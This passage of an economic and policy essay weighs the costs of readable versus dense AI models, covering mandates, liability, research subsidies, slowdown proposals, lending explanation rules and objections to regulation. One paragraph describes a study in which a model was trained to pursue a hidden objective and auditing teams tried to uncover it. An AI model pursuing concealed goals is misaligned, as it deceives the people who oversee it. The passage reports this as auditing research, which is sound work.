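| 2 | $1.7 billion | 10% | 17 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | $11.4 billion | 70% | Impossible | 23 points |
| 100 | $91 billion | 557% | Impossible | Impossible |

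If all competitors had to build interpretable models, a developer would avoid most of the loss in revenue and market position, because customers would have no stronger dense model to switch to. Every developer would still face the compute cost but could pass much of it on to customers. If customers kept buying as much as before, a 10 percent price rise would cover a doubling of compute. But chips might still be scarce. If each token took 1.4 times the compute, the industry could serve about 29 percent fewer tokens with the chips it has.

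Anthropic's Dario Amodei has moved toward binding rules, though not rules about architecture. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company can put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

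The pacing principle could in practice become a mandate for interpretable models. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes it, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard for its capabilities. If the standard required evidence about the model's internal workings that developers could not obtain from a dense network, a dense model would earn nothing, and an interpretable model would be worth building even if it were much less capable.

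Congress may not pass such a law soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

Liability raises the share of the damage that the developer bears. In the table, raising that share from 10 to 50 percent makes a multiplier of 2 worthwhile at a reduction of 3.4 points instead of 17. The effect is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. It also depends on the legal test. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI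 regulations. As long as nobody sells a readable frontier model, a court would probably not find a company careless for selling a dense one. That defence would be harder to make if a readable design had a multiplier near 1.

Readability can also increase a developer's liability. If the network's internal record shows which part caused a harmful output, a victim can use that record in court, while the maker of an opaque model can say that nobody knows the cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, reduces the protection that opacity gives. It lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

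Government purchases add to a developer's everyday gains, but they would have to be very large to influence frontier models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. A $200 million contract would cover only a seventh of the $1.4 billion cost of training a separate readable frontier model with a multiplier of 2, though it would more than cover the $110 million that a multiplier of 1.06 adds over six months. Governments might have more influence over small models for narrow purposes, such as checking benefit claims, because these wouldn't have to match frontier models.

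A research subsidy could reduce the multiplier. Competitors can copy a published design, so a developer that pays for the research receives only part of the benefit. This is the usual argument for public funding. Lowering the multiplier from 2 to 1.2 would save one developer about $1.3 billion every six months. Some useful experiments would cost far less than that. Training the dense baseline that Steerling-8B lacks would take roughly 161,000 processor-hours, or about $240,000 at $1.50 an hour. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, would support AI research and establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

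### Using a slowdown to pay for readability

A developer loses less by being late if there is an agreed slowdown. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model, and suggested that democracies use export controls on chips to build a lead, then use part of that lead to work on interpretability.

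In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies and governments to coordinate on slowing capability gains. He argues that this would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Interpretability is one of the uses he gives for that time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His proposal doesn't require a readable architecture. Anthropic's own interpretability research has mostly been post-hoc, so the company might spend the time on better tools for interpreting dense models.

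If developers hold capability constant while chips and methods keep improving, growth in effective compute could nevertheless offset a large compute penalty. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". With 15-fold growth a year, one year would offset a 15-fold penalty and two years a 225-fold penalty, which is within OpenAI's range for sparse networks. If the agreement also stopped methods from improving, growth would be about fivefold a year, and two years would offset only a 25-fold penalty. Developers would still face higher serving costs and need a way to keep large sparse networks readable.

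Anthropic has already accepted a shorter delay on its own. Mynavi News reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. At the same growth rate, six weeks equals a multiplier of about 1.4. A company willing to wait that long might accept a constraint of that size if it expected a comparable gain in safety.

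Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. If the wait stopped all progress, it would equal a multiplier of 1.6 to 2. A regulator could shorten the wait for models whose internals evaluators can check, which would give developers a direct commercial reason to build such models.

International agreement looks unlikely for now. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei acknowledges that even some coordination among companies in democratic countries raises legal difficulties and would need government support.

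### Demand from lenders and banks

Lending is a natural market for readable models because US lenders have long had to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

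The commentary accepts a simple method for additive scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. If $g_i(x_i)$ is the applicant's points for factor $i$ and $\bar g_i$ is the average among applicants at or just above the passing score, the lender calculates

$$s_i = \bar g_i - g_i(x_i)$$

and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 35 points for income, 18 for time at the current address and 22 for payment history, where the averages are 40, 20 and 50. The shortfalls are 5, 2 and 28, so payment history is the main reason.

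A lender that uses a dense network has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, and may name the wrong factor as the reason for a refusal. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model, but that model can be a small scorecard. The lender can use a language model to extract facts from documents and the scorecard to make the decision. The concept module in Steerling-8B would be an awkward substitute for the scorecard. A concept for debt might contribute strongly to a refusal because the application discusses debt, whether or not the applicant owes too much.

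Bank supervisors have recently relaxed their expectations. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, among checks that may be more practical than examining a model's theory. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

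The guidance still gives banks some reason to prefer readable models. It treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends closer scrutiny of the models that matter most to a bank. Under the guidance, banks should also understand the models they buy from vendors, who may not share their code or data. A readable model could reduce the cost of that work, and a bank might pay up to that much more for it.

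Guide Labs hopes to sell to organizations with such needs. *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay by its chief executive (Adebayo, 2024, revised 2026), names hiring, medicine and legal work as areas that demand reliability. Adebayo reports that suppressing certain concepts in Steerling-8B cut harmful outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a better result than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. That would be a useful feature if outsiders confirmed it, though 29 percent is still high. He also calls the model "fully transparent by design", a stronger claim than any in the company's technical report.

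The essay names no customer, price or contract, so it is evidence of what the company offers but not of what buyers will pay. The legal rules are independent evidence that lenders need reasons for their decisions, but cheaper products can supply those reasons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei cited mortgage decisions as a case where the need for explanations blocks the use of AI, and said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. If that works, Guide Labs would have to compete with explanations of a more capable dense model.

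### Objections to a mandate

Lawmakers who wanted to require readable networks would have no agreed way to measure readability. For example, training on more text worsened readability by OpenAI's measure but improved it by one of Guide Labs' measures. Developers could also improve a score without making the model easier to understand, for instance by sending more of the output through unlabelled concepts.

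A regulator could instead test whether people can find a model's flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. All but one succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Regulators could plant flaws in readable and dense models and compare how often auditors find them. Such a test might also show that a readable architecture is unnecessary, since the successful teams in this experiment studied a dense model.

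A mandate might also write the wrong method into law. Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was too immature for governments to require companies to test models with it, because nobody could say what the law should require. He preferred that companies disclose how they use it. His objection is stronger against laws that require a particular architecture. Requiring sparse weights could multiply the compute a model needs by 100 or more, while requiring concept modules would make only the last step of the computation explainable. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by requiring a result, such as a minimum rate of finding planted flaws, and leaving the method to developers.

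Developers might move to countries without the rule. If the law applies to sales instead of the place of development, they would also have to give up the market to escape it. The EU AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU. A law on sales works less well for a model that a company uses only internally, and foreign competitors could still overtake developers that comply. If a country's developers were six months ahead and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, they could accept a multiplier of about 3.9 before losing their lead. Amodei proposes extending the lead by restricting China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centers, which would leave room for a somewhat larger penalty.
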